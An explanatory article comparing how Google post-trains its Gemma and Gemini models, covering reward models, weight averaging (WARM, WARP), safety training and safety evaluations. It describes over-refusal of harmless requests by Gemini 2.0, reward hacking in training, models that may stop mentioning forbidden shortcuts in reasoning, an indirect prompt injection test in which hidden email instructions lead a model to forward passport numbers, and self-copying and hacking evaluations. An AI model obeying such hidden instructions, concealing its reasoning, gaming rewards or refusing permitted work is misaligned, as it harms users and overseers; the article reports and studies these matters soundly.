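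The critic matters for alignment because Google wrote down its criteria for a good answer. With a reward model, the standard is implicit in thousands of choices, and even the developers have to infer it. If Google published the criteria, outsiders could compare them with Gemini's behavior and look for ones that might explain a particular habit. The Gemini 3 Pro model card also mentions critic feedback, so Google kept using the method after Gemini 2.5.

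The closest parallel in the Gemma reports is Gemma 1's judge, which applied written criteria to help the team choose demonstrations, not to reward the policy. The Gemma 3 report doesn't list a critic among its rewards, though its wording doesn't rule one out.

### Learning to think

Google trained Gemini's thinking models with reinforcement learning to use more computation on a problem before answering, generating up to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The method began with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. By Gemini 2.5, the models could reason this way about any kind of task and determine how long to do so.

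In the usual form of this training, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Training makes correct answers more likely, along with the reasoning that came before them. If checking intermediate results often prevents mistakes, the model will gradually do it more, even if no demonstration taught it to.

*Gemini 2.5* doesn't say whether Google also rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself. This matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model may stop taking the shortcut or may just stop mentioning it.

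Google discloses even less about Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* explains how to switch thinking on with a marker in the system message and how the model separates its reasoning from the answer, but not how Gemma learned to reason. It cites OpenAI's document on o1, an early reasoning model, for the thinking mode, but cites the Gemini 2.5 report for other components. The main reasoning results are all with thinking switched on, so they don't show how much the mode contributes.

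Google could have used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 4 to reason, since Gemma 3 was already trained with rewards for mathematics and code. But rewards only help if the model sometimes succeeds, and a small model may never solve a hard problem by chance. E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, scores 37.5% on the 2026 AIME, above Gemma 3 27B's 20.8%. A model that small more plausibly started by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, perhaps followed by reinforcement learning. The Gemini 3 models that generated synthetic data for Gemma 4 could have supplied the examples.

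If Gemma 4 learned to reason by imitating Gemini, its reasoning may look like Gemini's without helping it reach answers in the same way. A model trained on its own successes tends to keep the steps that help it reach the answer, while a model trained by imitation can also copy steps that helped only its teacher. For example, Gemma 4 might write "let me check that" because Gemini often does, and then repeat its own mistake. If researchers found that Gemma 4's reasoning didn't match how it reached its answers, they couldn't assume the same of Gemini.

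### How much the two families share

The table summarizes the disclosed rewards and algorithms. Gemma 4 has no row because its report names no rewards or algorithm.

| Model | Human preferences | Verifiable rewards | Graded against written criteria | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | Reward model, English only | None named | Only to choose demonstrations | "Novel"; J-BOND for 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Larger reward model, English only | None named | None named | Similar to 1.1's |
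| Gemma 3 | Averaged reward models | Code and mathematics | None named | "Improved" BOND |
| Gemini 1.0 | Reward model | None named | None named | Not named |
| Gemini 2.5 | Data Reward Model | Yes, tasks not listed | Critic | Not named |

Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 have the most in common, since both combine human preferences with verifiable rewards. Both ingredients were common in post-training by 2025. Olmo 3's developers, who are outside Google, also published preference data and problems for reinforcement learning. The overlap therefore doesn't show that Google used the same reward model, algorithm or environments for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5.

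Some parts would be easier to share than others. Mathematics problems with known answers and a system for running code safely work for a model of any size, so Google would have little reason to build them twice. Preference data is harder to reuse because it is most informative when it covers the kinds of answers the policy produces, and a small model makes mistakes that a large one doesn't. If Google did share its verifiable rewards but not its preference data, Gemma and Gemini would have learned from the same mathematics problems but from different comparisons about when to refuse and how cautious to be.

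## Averaging the weights of several models

For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google trained several models and averaged their weights into one. Averaging can cancel out some of the effects of chance on each training run, such as those from the order of the prompts or from a few mislabeled comparisons that the reward model memorized. Google DeepMind researchers published two such methods in 2024, WARM for averaging reward models and WARP for averaging policies.

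### When averaging weights works

Developers average two models of the same shape by taking the mean of each parameter's two values. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than either original. The main alternative is an ensemble, which runs every model and averages their outputs, so the compute it needs grows with the number of models.

It is surprising that averaging weights works, because a neural network multiplies its parameters together in layer after layer. For example, suppose a tiny model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and turns an input *x* into *abx*. The output is 6*x* when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and also when *a* = −2 and *b* = −3. An ensemble of these two models, which averages their outputs, still gives 6*x*, but averaging their parameters sets both to zero, so the resulting model always outputs zero. Large networks trained separately from scratch have a similar problem,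 since they can solve the same task with quite different arrangements of weights.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly. Suppose two copies of the model start at (2, 3), and training moves one to (2.2, 2.8) and the other to (2.1, 3.1). Averaging their outputs gives 6.335*x*, and averaging their parameters gives 6.3425*x*, which is almost the same.

Researchers call the general pattern linear mode connectivity. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

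$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

Acc is accuracy on test data. If both models are right 76% of the time, every mixture of the two should be right at least 76% of the time. This pattern has been observed in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a given pair of models. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in *Model soups* (2022) that an average of several fine-tuned models is often better than the best single one, so developers who have tried several settings can use runs they would otherwise have thrown away.

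Google can't average a Gemma model's weights with those of a much larger Gemini model, because their parameters don't correspond one to one. Gemma may instead have learned from a large Gemini model's text, probabilities or rewards.

### WARM: one reward model from several

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied weight averaging to reward models. They fine-tuned *M* reward models from the same pre-trained language model, on the same comparisons, and took the mean:

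$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The runs have to differ, since averaging identical models changes nothing. The team therefore gave each run the comparisons in a different order and slightly varied settings such as the learning rate. They also tried starting the runs from different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints. Averaging checkpoints from a single run takes less compute, but it gave lower accuracy.

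An ensemble of reward models can also make rewards more reliable, but every model in it has to score every answer. That would take a lot of compute for Gemma 2 27B, whose reward model may have about 270 billion parameters. An ensemble of six would have about 1.6 trillion parameters, while averaging their weights would produce a single model with about 270 billion.

Ramé and colleagues also claim that averaging weights is more robust to wrong labels than using an ensemble. Preference data contains many wrong labels, because raters get tired, misunderstand the task or fall back on simple criteria such as length. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

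To test the claim, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training comparisons, then trained two reward models and combined them in both ways. The weight average reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training examples. On summaries from other models, where accuracy matters most, it was more accurate, but by at most about two percentage points.

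The team's explanation uses a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features of an answer and the second weights them to produce a score. If each training run has a probability *p* of learning a certain feature, that feature's influence on the score is proportional to *p* in a large ensemble. In a weight average, it is proportional to *p*², because averaging shrinks both the detection of the feature and its weight in the second layer. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence with either method, but one that only a fifth of runs learn keeps 20% of its influence in an ensemble and 4% in a weight average. Memorized errors tend to be learned by few runs, because each run memorizes different ones.

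The same reasoning explains why WARM can't fix biases that the raters share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of length. If most raters prefer longer answers, every reward model will learn to reward length, *p* will be close to 1, and the average will reward length too. WARM therefore protects a policy much better from accidents of training than from shared biases, which are usually more worrying for alignment. Averaging also leaves developers with a single model, whereas with an ensemble they can treat disagreement among its members about an answer as a warning and lower the reward.

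### The summarization experiment

The main test of WARM used reinforcement learning to improve summaries. The policy and reward models came from PaLM, Google's model family before Gemini. A large PaLM model, prompted to imitate human preferences, labeled the comparisons instead of people, so the researchers could also use it to judge which of two finished policies wrote better summaries.

A separate, larger reward model not used in training also scored the policies. As training continued, these scores rose and then collapsed, which indicates reward hacking. The collapse came later when the policy trained on an average of more reward models. A weight average of two reward models also did better than an ensemble of two.

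The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on a reward model made by averaging the weights of six reward models. The labeler preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 99.8% of the time, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

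A win rate of 79.4% is a large improvement for a method that requires no extra computation when the reward model is in use. But the judge also produced the training labels, so the result shows that WARM captured the judge's preferences more faithfully, which doesn't establish that people would like the summaries better. A conversational assistant handles a much wider range of prompts than a summarizer. WARM may help more in that setting, because the policy moves further from the reward model's training data, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

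### WARP: three kinds of averaging

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applies weight averaging to the policy instead of the reward model. Reinforcement learning can make a model forget what it learned in pre-training, exploit the reward model or give less varied answers. In the extreme case, it may refuse almost every request. The usual KL penalty limits these problems by keeping the policy close to a fixed anchor, its starting model, but a strong penalty also keeps the policy from improving much. WARP is designed to get more reward for the same amount of drift by averaging weights at three stages.

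The first average gives the policy a moving anchor, as in J-BOND. After each training step, the anchor's weights change as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

EMA stands for exponential moving average, and $\mu$ is usually 0.01. At that value, the starting model's weight in the anchor shrinks by 1% per step, so it halves after 69 steps. The penalty restrains sudden changes, but the policy can still move far from the starting model over thousands of steps. In the team's experiments, policies with a fixed anchor stopped improving at a reward of about −0.62 under a strong penalty and −0.46 under one a tenth as strong. With no penalty, reward and drift both rose very fast, largely through reward hacking. The moving anchor gave a better balance between reward and drift than any of the fixed anchors.

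Next, WARP merges several policies that trained separately from the same starting model. In the Gemma experiments there were usually two, which differed only in the order of their prompts. Let $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ be the changes that training made to each policy's weights, and $\Omega$ the angle between these changes. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines them as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

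With $\lambda$ at 0.5, both policies count equally. In the experiments, the changes from separate runs were almost perpendicular, with $\Omega$ close to 90°. An ordinary average of two perpendicular changes is only 71% as long as either one, so it pulls the merged model back toward the start and loses some of the reward. SLERP keeps the full length. The SLERP merge earned a higher reward than either policy or their ordinary average, but also drifted slightly more.

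The last average deliberately goes back part of the way to the starting model. The team calls it linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI):

$$\theta^{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

In a simplified example, the model has two parameters. Both policies start at (1, 1), and each run changes only one parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Distance from the start |
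|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Policy A | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Policy B | (1, 3) | 2 |
| Ordinary average | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
| SLERP with λ = 0.5 | (2.41, 2.41) | 2 |
| LITI with η = 0.3 | (1.42, 1.42) | 0.6 |

If policy A had learned to explain the danger of chlorine gas and policy B had learned to suggest a safer cleaner, the ordinary average would keep half of each change, while SLERP would keep 71%.

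Giving up 70% of the distance in the last step reduces drift proportionally more than it reduces the added reward. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, while reward grows roughly in proportion to it. Going 30% of the way would then keep about 30% of the added reward with only 9% of the drift. Real policies move too far for these figures to be exact, but Ramé and colleagues also found that drift fell proportionally more than reward. The interpolated model then becomes the starting point for another round of WARP. A developer can stop after any round and choose $\eta$ according to how much drift is acceptable.

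### WARP's results on Gemma

The team applied WARP to Gemma 7B for five rounds, then compared its answers with those of three Mistral models. In the scores below, a tie counts as 0, "slightly better" as 0.5, "better" as 1 and "much better" as 1.5. A negative score means the Mistral model did better.

| Gemma 7B policy | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
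| Gemma 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A single run with a moving anchor did about as well as Gemma 1.1, so the improvement over Gemma 1.1 seems to come from merging and interpolation. The improvement is modest and stops after the third round. Three rounds with two policies each took 46,000 training steps in total, about five times the 9,000 of a standard run. The table has no single policy trained for that long, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

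The policy from the third round also beat Gemma 1.1 on standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and 31.0 compared with 25.6 on the harder MATH. Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, were close, at 57.6 and 56.4. The gains in mathematics are somewhat surprising because the training prompts were conversational. Ordinary reinforcement learning may have damaged the model's mathematical ability, and WARP may have preserved more of it. But Gemma 1.1 came from a different training process, so averaging is not the only difference between the two models.

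Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only for policies close to the SFT model. WARP can make better use of that reward model but can't correct its errors. They also write that repeated merging would require a safety assessment at each round. That seems sensible, because a merged policy is a new model and might comply with a harmful request that the models it was made from refused.

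### What Google averaged in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Google first reported averaging in *Gemma 2*, which came out in the same month as the WARP paper. The report describes it in two sentences that don't quite match. The overview of post-training lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, then states that the team averaged "the models obtained after each phase". The sentence under the heading "Model merging" describes averaging models from runs of the pipeline with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

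The phrase about phases could mean that the team averaged the models from several supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs, started several RLHF runs from that average, and averaged the resulting models too. This reading fits the sentence about hyperparameters. The phrase could also mean that the team averaged the SFT model with the RLHF model, which would resemble WARP's interpolation back toward the initial model. The team may have done both.

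Which models the team averaged affects how much reinforcement learning changed the released Gemma 2. If RLHF taught several models to refuse some kind of request, averaging those models would probably preserve the refusals in full. Averaging one RLHF model equally with the SFT model would instead halve the change RLHF made to the weights, and the released model might refuse less often than the reward model favored. It would also be closer to its teacher, since the SFT model learned mainly from the teacher's answers.

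The averaging described in the Gemma 2 report is closer to *Model soups* than to WARP as published, with policies from reinforcement learning among the averaged models. The report doesn't mention WARP's moving anchor, spherical interpolation or repeated rounds. It also doesn't mention averaging reward models.

For Gemma 3, the Gemma Team used improved versions of WARM, which produces the reward, and WARP, which uses it. The team also used BOND, which can be combined with WARP. Ramé and colleagues trained each policy with REINFORCE, but developers could use J-BOND instead and then merge and interpolate as usual. This is a plausible reconstruction of Gemma 3's procedure, but the team doesn't give the number of reward models or policies, the number of rounds or the value of $\eta$. A small $\eta$ in the last step would have kept Gemma 3 close to what it had learned by distillation, while skipping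 that step would have let reinforcement learning change the model much more.

### Whether Google averages Gemini's weights

The descriptions of post-training in *Gemini*, *Gemini 2.5* and the Gemini 3 Pro model card cover demonstrations, reward models and reinforcement learning. None of them mentions merging models, averaging weights, WARM or WARP. Google may not use these methods for Gemini, or it may use them without saying so.

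The omission is weak evidence against their use. These documents also leave out the name of Gemini's reinforcement learning algorithm, and Gemini certainly has one. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Google averages Gemini's weights, and a 90% chance that it would leave this out of such short descriptions if it did, reading them should lower the first estimate only to 47%. Google has also published both methods in detail and named them for Gemma 3, so it doesn't seem to regard the techniques themselves as secret, though it could still want to hide which ones matter for its commercial models.

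Google has practical reasons to use WARM. Training several reward models takes little compute compared with training a large policy, and scoring a response with the averaged model takes no more compute than with a single one. Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on PaLM and published it a month before the first Gemma release, so they weren't designing it for small open models. But Gemini 2.5 also relies on verifiable rewards and a critic, which averaging reward models doesn't improve. WARM could therefore matter less for Gemini than for Gemma, even if Google uses it for both.

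WARP is harder to judge. A merged model costs no more to run than a single one, which is particularly attractive for Gemini because Google pays to run it for users. Ramé and colleagues stress this advantage for large-scale deployment, and they present the extra training as a useful way to put more computation into alignment. But WARP multiplies the computation needed for reinforcement learning, which Google had already increased considerably for Gemini 2.5. A team with a fixed budget might prefer one long run to several shorter ones. The WARP paper mentions Gemini as an example of a conversational agent and uses a scoring method from Gemini 1.5, but its main experiments are on Gemma.

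Research outside these two papers suggests that merging is still useful for newer models, but not reliably. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models trained for different tasks kept much more of their ability after merging when they had been trained by reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. This held for three reinforcement learning algorithms and for models with up to 24 billion parameters. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which AI agents carry out post-training research, one agent averaged two reinforcement-learning models that each scored about 57. The merged model scored 59.95 and beat both originals on every task but one. This was a single merge scored on a development test, so it illustrates the possible benefit but doesn't reliably measure it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that the results of merging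 varied with model size and the mix of tasks.

Success on Gemma 7B is weak evidence that averaging works on a much larger model, so Google would have had to test it on Gemini itself. Google has probably at least tried both WARM and WARP on Gemini, and WARM is more likely to have become part of the recipe. If Gemini's post-training doesn't use WARP, Gemini may have moved further from its fine-tuned starting point than Gemma did, and a habit that both models learned in reinforcement learning could be stronger in Gemini.

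## Safety training and safety evaluation

Google teaches a model what to refuse through demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning, the same steps it uses for the rest of post-training. It has published a fairly detailed account of this safety training for Gemini, with examples and some failure rates, but for Gemma it has mostly published its policies and an overall conclusion from its own tests. Gemma 2 is the exception, because Google ran the same dangerous-capability tests on it as on several Gemini models and published the scores side by side.

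### The content policies

Google's content policies define the kinds of output its models shouldn't produce. The Gemma Team lists six kinds for Gemma 3, as Google did for Gemma 2, and presents them as "in line with Gemini models". *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists six, which differ slightly from Gemma 3's.

| Content | Gemma 2 and 3 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 4 |
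|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Dangerous content | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Sexually explicit content | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Hate speech | One item with harassment | Listed | Listed |
| Harassment | One item with hate speech | Listed | Listed |
| Harmful personal information | Listed | Only in the accompanying text | Not listed |
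| Medical advice against consensus | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

Gemma 4's list has five items but covers only four of Gemma 3's, because it separates hate speech from harassment. It omits the other two, which are personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

This is poor evidence that Google stopped training Gemma to avoid either. Gemini 2.5's list has no separate item for personal information, but the text below it gives harmful personal data as an example of what the policies should keep out of the model's answers. Google also filtered personal information out of Gemma 4's training data. The examples attached to Gemma 4's items, such as "dehumanizing members of protected groups" for hate speech, are the same as Gemini 2.5's, so the Gemma 4 list is probably based on a Gemini one.

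The missing medical item is harder to explain, because Gemini 2.5's list includes it. Google may have moved it to another policy, shortened the list for the report, or decided that an open model that developers adapt for medicine needs a different rule. The obvious way to find out is to ask Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 the same questions, for example about unproven cancer cures.

The published policy lists contain only headings. When Google collected safety prompts for Gemini 1.0, it divided its policies into about 20 types of harm, including unsound medical advice. When it tested the finished Ultra and Pro models, it found the most room for improvement in medical advice and harassment. The Gemma reports don't break results down by type of harm, so a model could have a low overall rate of violations and still do poorly in one area.

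For Gemini 2.5, Google also wrote two rules about what the model should do. It should fulfill a request unless no response could serve the user's goals without violating a policy, and if it has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without assuming bad intent. These rules matter because a model could comply with all six prohibitions by refusing every request. Gemma's lists include no such rules, though Google did test Gemma 4 for unjustified refusals.

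### How Google trains its models to refuse

The Gemma Team describes Gemma 3's safety training in two sentences. The team filtered the pre-training data to make both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content, and used SFT and RLHF to "steer the model away from undesirable behavior". Google had described Gemma 2's training in the same words. The safety section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is vaguer still, mentioning "train-time mitigations" but naming only data filtering.

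The Gemini 1.0 report describes safety training step by step. Google first collected prompts likely to draw harmful answers from an untrained model. Policy experts and engineers wrote some after seeing the model fail. Language models generated others from a policy and a few keywords, and automated tests found more.

People wrote some of the answers to these prompts. For the rest, Google adapted Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles. If a prompt asks how to fill a closed room with chlorine gas, for example, a language model receives the prompt, some candidate answers and a version of Google's policy on dangerous content. It revises the answers to fit the policy and picks the best, which becomes a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. The policy text varies with the type of harm. For a question about an election,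 for instance, it includes an instruction to stay neutral.

For reinforcement learning, Google gathered comparisons of answers to harmful prompts and added them to the data for its general reward model. Its scores therefore reflected both safety and helpfulness, and the proportions of the two kinds of data could affect how cautious the language model became. Google doesn't give those proportions for Gemini or Gemma.

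Google also described problems it encountered. A reply such as "I cannot help with that because it violates X policy" is harmless but unhelpful. New kinds of harmful prompt kept appearing, and it was hard to respond quickly with training that also generalized. Google found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about the policies themselves, so that they relied less on resemblance to earlier examples. It also found that text-only safety demonstrations were ineffective for harmful prompts that combined text and images, so it had to create separate demonstrations with images.

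That last finding matters for Gemma 3, which added image input to the main Gemma line. The Gemma 3 Technical Report mentions evaluating the new image abilities but not whether the team made safety demonstrations with images. If Gemma 3 learned to refuse from text alone, the Gemini finding suggests that it would often fail to refuse harmful prompts that included an image.

An example from the Gemini 1.0 report also shows how much Google's idea of a good refusal can change. A user asks for a credible landing page for a website claiming that the Earth is flat. An older Google chatbot writes the page, while the newer Gemini model calls the request "ethically questionable", recommends scientific sources and offers advice in case the page is satire. Google presents the Gemini answer as both safer and more helpful. Under the Gemini 2.5 rules, it looks more like an unnecessary refusal, because misinformation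 isn't on their list of prohibited content and the user doesn't get the page.

### Caution and helpfulness in Gemini 2.5

Google's safety training for Gemini 2.5 follows the same outline. Google filters the pre-training data, has models and people revise demonstrations, and uses reinforcement learning in which a critic supplies part of the reward. Since Gemini 2.0, Google has also tested during pre-training how easily the model can be steered toward different viewpoints and values, which helps with aligning the model later. When collecting demonstrations, Google now looks for prompts the model refuses unnecessarily as well as prompts it answers harmfully.

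Google had reason to look for unnecessary refusals because it found that Gemini 2.0 was substantially safer than 1.5 but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. The table compares each of three models with the 1.5 model of the same class. The report doesn't make clear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

| Change from Gemini 1.5 | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
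| Violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, prompts with images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Gemini 2.5 lost some of 2.0's safety gains and became much more helpful. Google's reviewers read the flagged answers and found that almost all the apparent losses were false alarms or minor. These losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. Automated scoring probably does exaggerate violations when a model starts to engage with borderline requests, but the reviewers were judging their own company's model.

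The change complicates any comparison with Gemma. Gemma 3 came out between Gemini 2.0 and the full release of 2.5. If its teacher was a Gemini 2.0 model, Gemma 3 may have learned some of that generation's excessive caution just as Google was training Gemini to be less cautious. A researcher who found Gemma 3 more cautious than Gemini 2.5 could then mistake a difference in timing for a difference between the two families.

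### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Google automated much of this for Gemini 2.5. Some Gemini models write ordinary-language prompts meant to make the target model break a policy or give an unhelpful answer. Others score the responses, and the attacking models use the scores to improve their next attempts. Google can produce thousands of informative examples an hour this way for each area it wants to test, and it uses them to build evaluations and training data.

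The attackers got 1.5 Pro to produce dangerous content in 43.5% of cases, and 2.5 Pro in 24.3%. For Flash, the rate fell from 38.3% to 26.9%. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the attackers keep refining whatever works. They are most useful for comparing models that face the same attackers.

Unhelpful answers fell too, from 8.9% for 1.5 Pro to 6.1% for 2.5 Pro. The attackers also found slightly fewer unhelpful answers from 2.0 Flash than from 1.5 Flash (8.1% against 9.5%), even though 2.0 Flash did clearly worse on Google's standard test of helpfulness, as the table above shows. They were presumably finding unhelpful answers other than refusals of harmless requests, so how cautious a model looks can depend on who writes the prompts.

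A Gemini judge may share the blind spots of the Gemini model it evaluates. Google partly corrects for this by having human experts supply policies to the judges and continuing to use human red teams.

The first Gemma report mentions internal red teaming but gives no results, and the safety sections of the Gemma 3 and 4 reports don't describe automated red teaming. Google could easily run its existing automated attackers against Gemma, since they need only the target's answers, and it may well do so. It would have to run them again for Gemma, because prompts refined against Gemini wouldn't necessarily expose Gemma's weaknesses.

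### Instructions hidden in data

Google also trains Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In Google's test, the model can summarize a user's emails and send new ones. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to forward private information to the attacker. The attack succeeds if the model does so when the user asks for a summary. Google used made-up passport numbers as the private information and tested the attacks on 500 conversations it had not used to develop them.

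Google tried three automated methods for writing the hidden instructions. The table gives the success rate of the best instructions each method produced. The Gemini 1.5 values are calculated from the changes Google reported.

| Method | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 96.2% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Adding random text | 84.4% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
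| Invented scenarios | 82.2% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Google credits the improvement to adversarial training that it added in Gemini 2.5. It concludes that Pro is still less resilient than Flash and that greater capability makes the problem harder. The results for two of the attack methods fit that conclusion, but Pro did considerably better than Flash against the third. Even with the better results, the model would need other protection before anyone should trust it with private email.

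This matters for Gemma 4 because it can call functions and so can power the same kind of email assistant. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* explains the format for function calls and reports how well the models use tools, but has no results on hidden instructions. Gemma is also easier to attack in one respect, because two of Google's three attack methods rely on probabilities from inside the target model, which anyone who has downloaded Gemma can compute.

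### What Google publishes about violation rates

For the first two Gemma generations, Google published tables of scores on public safety benchmarks. Most of these measure bias, toxicity or truthfulness, and the results are mixed. From Gemma 1.1 7B to Gemma 2 9B, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to 50.3. On ToxiGen, where lower is better, the smallest model's score worsened from 29.6 to 48.3, while the 9B model scored about the same as the earlier 7B.

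Google's human comparisons look more favorable. Raters compared Gemma's answers to safety prompts with those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. With ties split evenly, Gemma 1.1 7B won 42.8% of the time, and the Gemma 2 models won 57.5% (2B), 57.8% (9B) and 55% (27B). The 2B model did as well as one more than ten times its size, and both beat a far more capable competitor, so safety in this sense depends much more on training than on capability. However, the prompts were Google's own, so the test rewarded Gemma for following Google's idea of a safe answer. Each prompt was also a single message, so the test couldn't show whether Gemma would keep refusing over a longer conversation.

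Neither table includes a Gemini model. Google ran some of the same benchmarks on Gemini 1.0, such as one on stereotypes in question answering, but scored them differently. It also noted that large models quickly reached close to 99% accuracy on most such tests, which makes those tests of little use for comparing Gemma with Gemini.

The most relevant measure is the violation rate, which is how often a model breaks the content policies when someone tries to make it. To measure this for Gemma 2 and 3, Google used many synthetic hostile prompts and had people label the answers. The Gemma Team describes Gemma 3's rate as "significantly low overall" but gives no figure. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* claims major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category and "minimal policy violations" at every size, also without figures.

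Google doesn't disclose much more about safety testing for Gemini than for Gemma. The changes in violations it reports for Gemini 2.5 come from tests that the developers used during training. A separate team runs the "assurance evaluations" that inform release decisions, and it withholds the prompts from the developers so that they can't train for them. Google describes those results without giving numbers, as it does for Gemma. Violation rates for 2.5 were lower than for earlier generations in most media, higher for images than for other input, and slightly higher when the model's reasoning was visible.

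Readers can still learn from those verbal results where Gemini is weak, and two of the results raise questions about Gemma 4. Anyone who runs Gemma 4 with thinking switched on can read its reasoning, but its developers don't say whether their raters judged the reasoning as well as the answers. Three of the five Gemma 4 models also accept audio, but the claim of minimal violations covers only text and images, while the Gemini 2.5 tests covered audio and video too.

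Google has published comparable results for Gemma and Gemini on whether the models memorize personal information. It gives a model 50 tokens from a training document, checks whether the model continues with the next 50, and then searches the memorized passages for personal data. It found none for Gemma 3 or for the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. For Gemma 2, it found less serious personal data in 0.00026% of the memorized material. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* doesn't include this test.

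### "The same rigorous safety evaluations"

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". This is Google's strongest claim that it treats Gemma and Gemini alike on safety, but it comes with no table of results. The claim's meaning depends on which evaluations Google was referring to.

Google doesn't give every Gemini model the same evaluations. It had outside groups test 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but as of the 2.5 report, those groups had not tested any Flash model. Google reserves this testing for the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. If Gemma 4 went through the same evaluations as a Flash model, Google's sentence would be true, but Gemma 4 would have had less scrutiny than Pro.

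This most likely means that Gemma 4 went through the same content-policy tests. Those would be easy to reuse, and Google tested both model families without safety filters. But without the numbers, outsiders can't check whether the two families violate the policies at similar rates.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do things like break into a computer or persuade someone of a falsehood, rather than how often its responses violate safety policy. Google ran an extensive set of these tests on Gemma 2 27B and reported the results next to those for Gemini. These results are the best published evidence on how the two families' dangerous capabilities compare.

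| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges, of 76 | 28 | 34 | 62 |
| Google's own hacking challenges, of 13 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Steps toward copying itself, of 45 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| Recognizing security patches | 74% | 72% | 67% |
| People who wanted to talk to it again | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| People persuaded to run unknown code | 14% | 11% | 17% |

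In the hacking challenges, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The self-copying tasks include setting up a language model on a cloud server and acquiring resources. None of the three models completed any of the ten tasks from start to finish, even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

Google also paid people to talk to the models. Many enjoyed talking to Gemma, and 80% felt a personal connection with it, compared with 82% for 1.5 Pro. When Gemma argued for the wrong answer to a factual question, people's beliefs didn't move measurably toward that answer, whereas a human persuader shifted them by 23%. In another test, no model persuaded people to give more to charity than they gave without any conversation.

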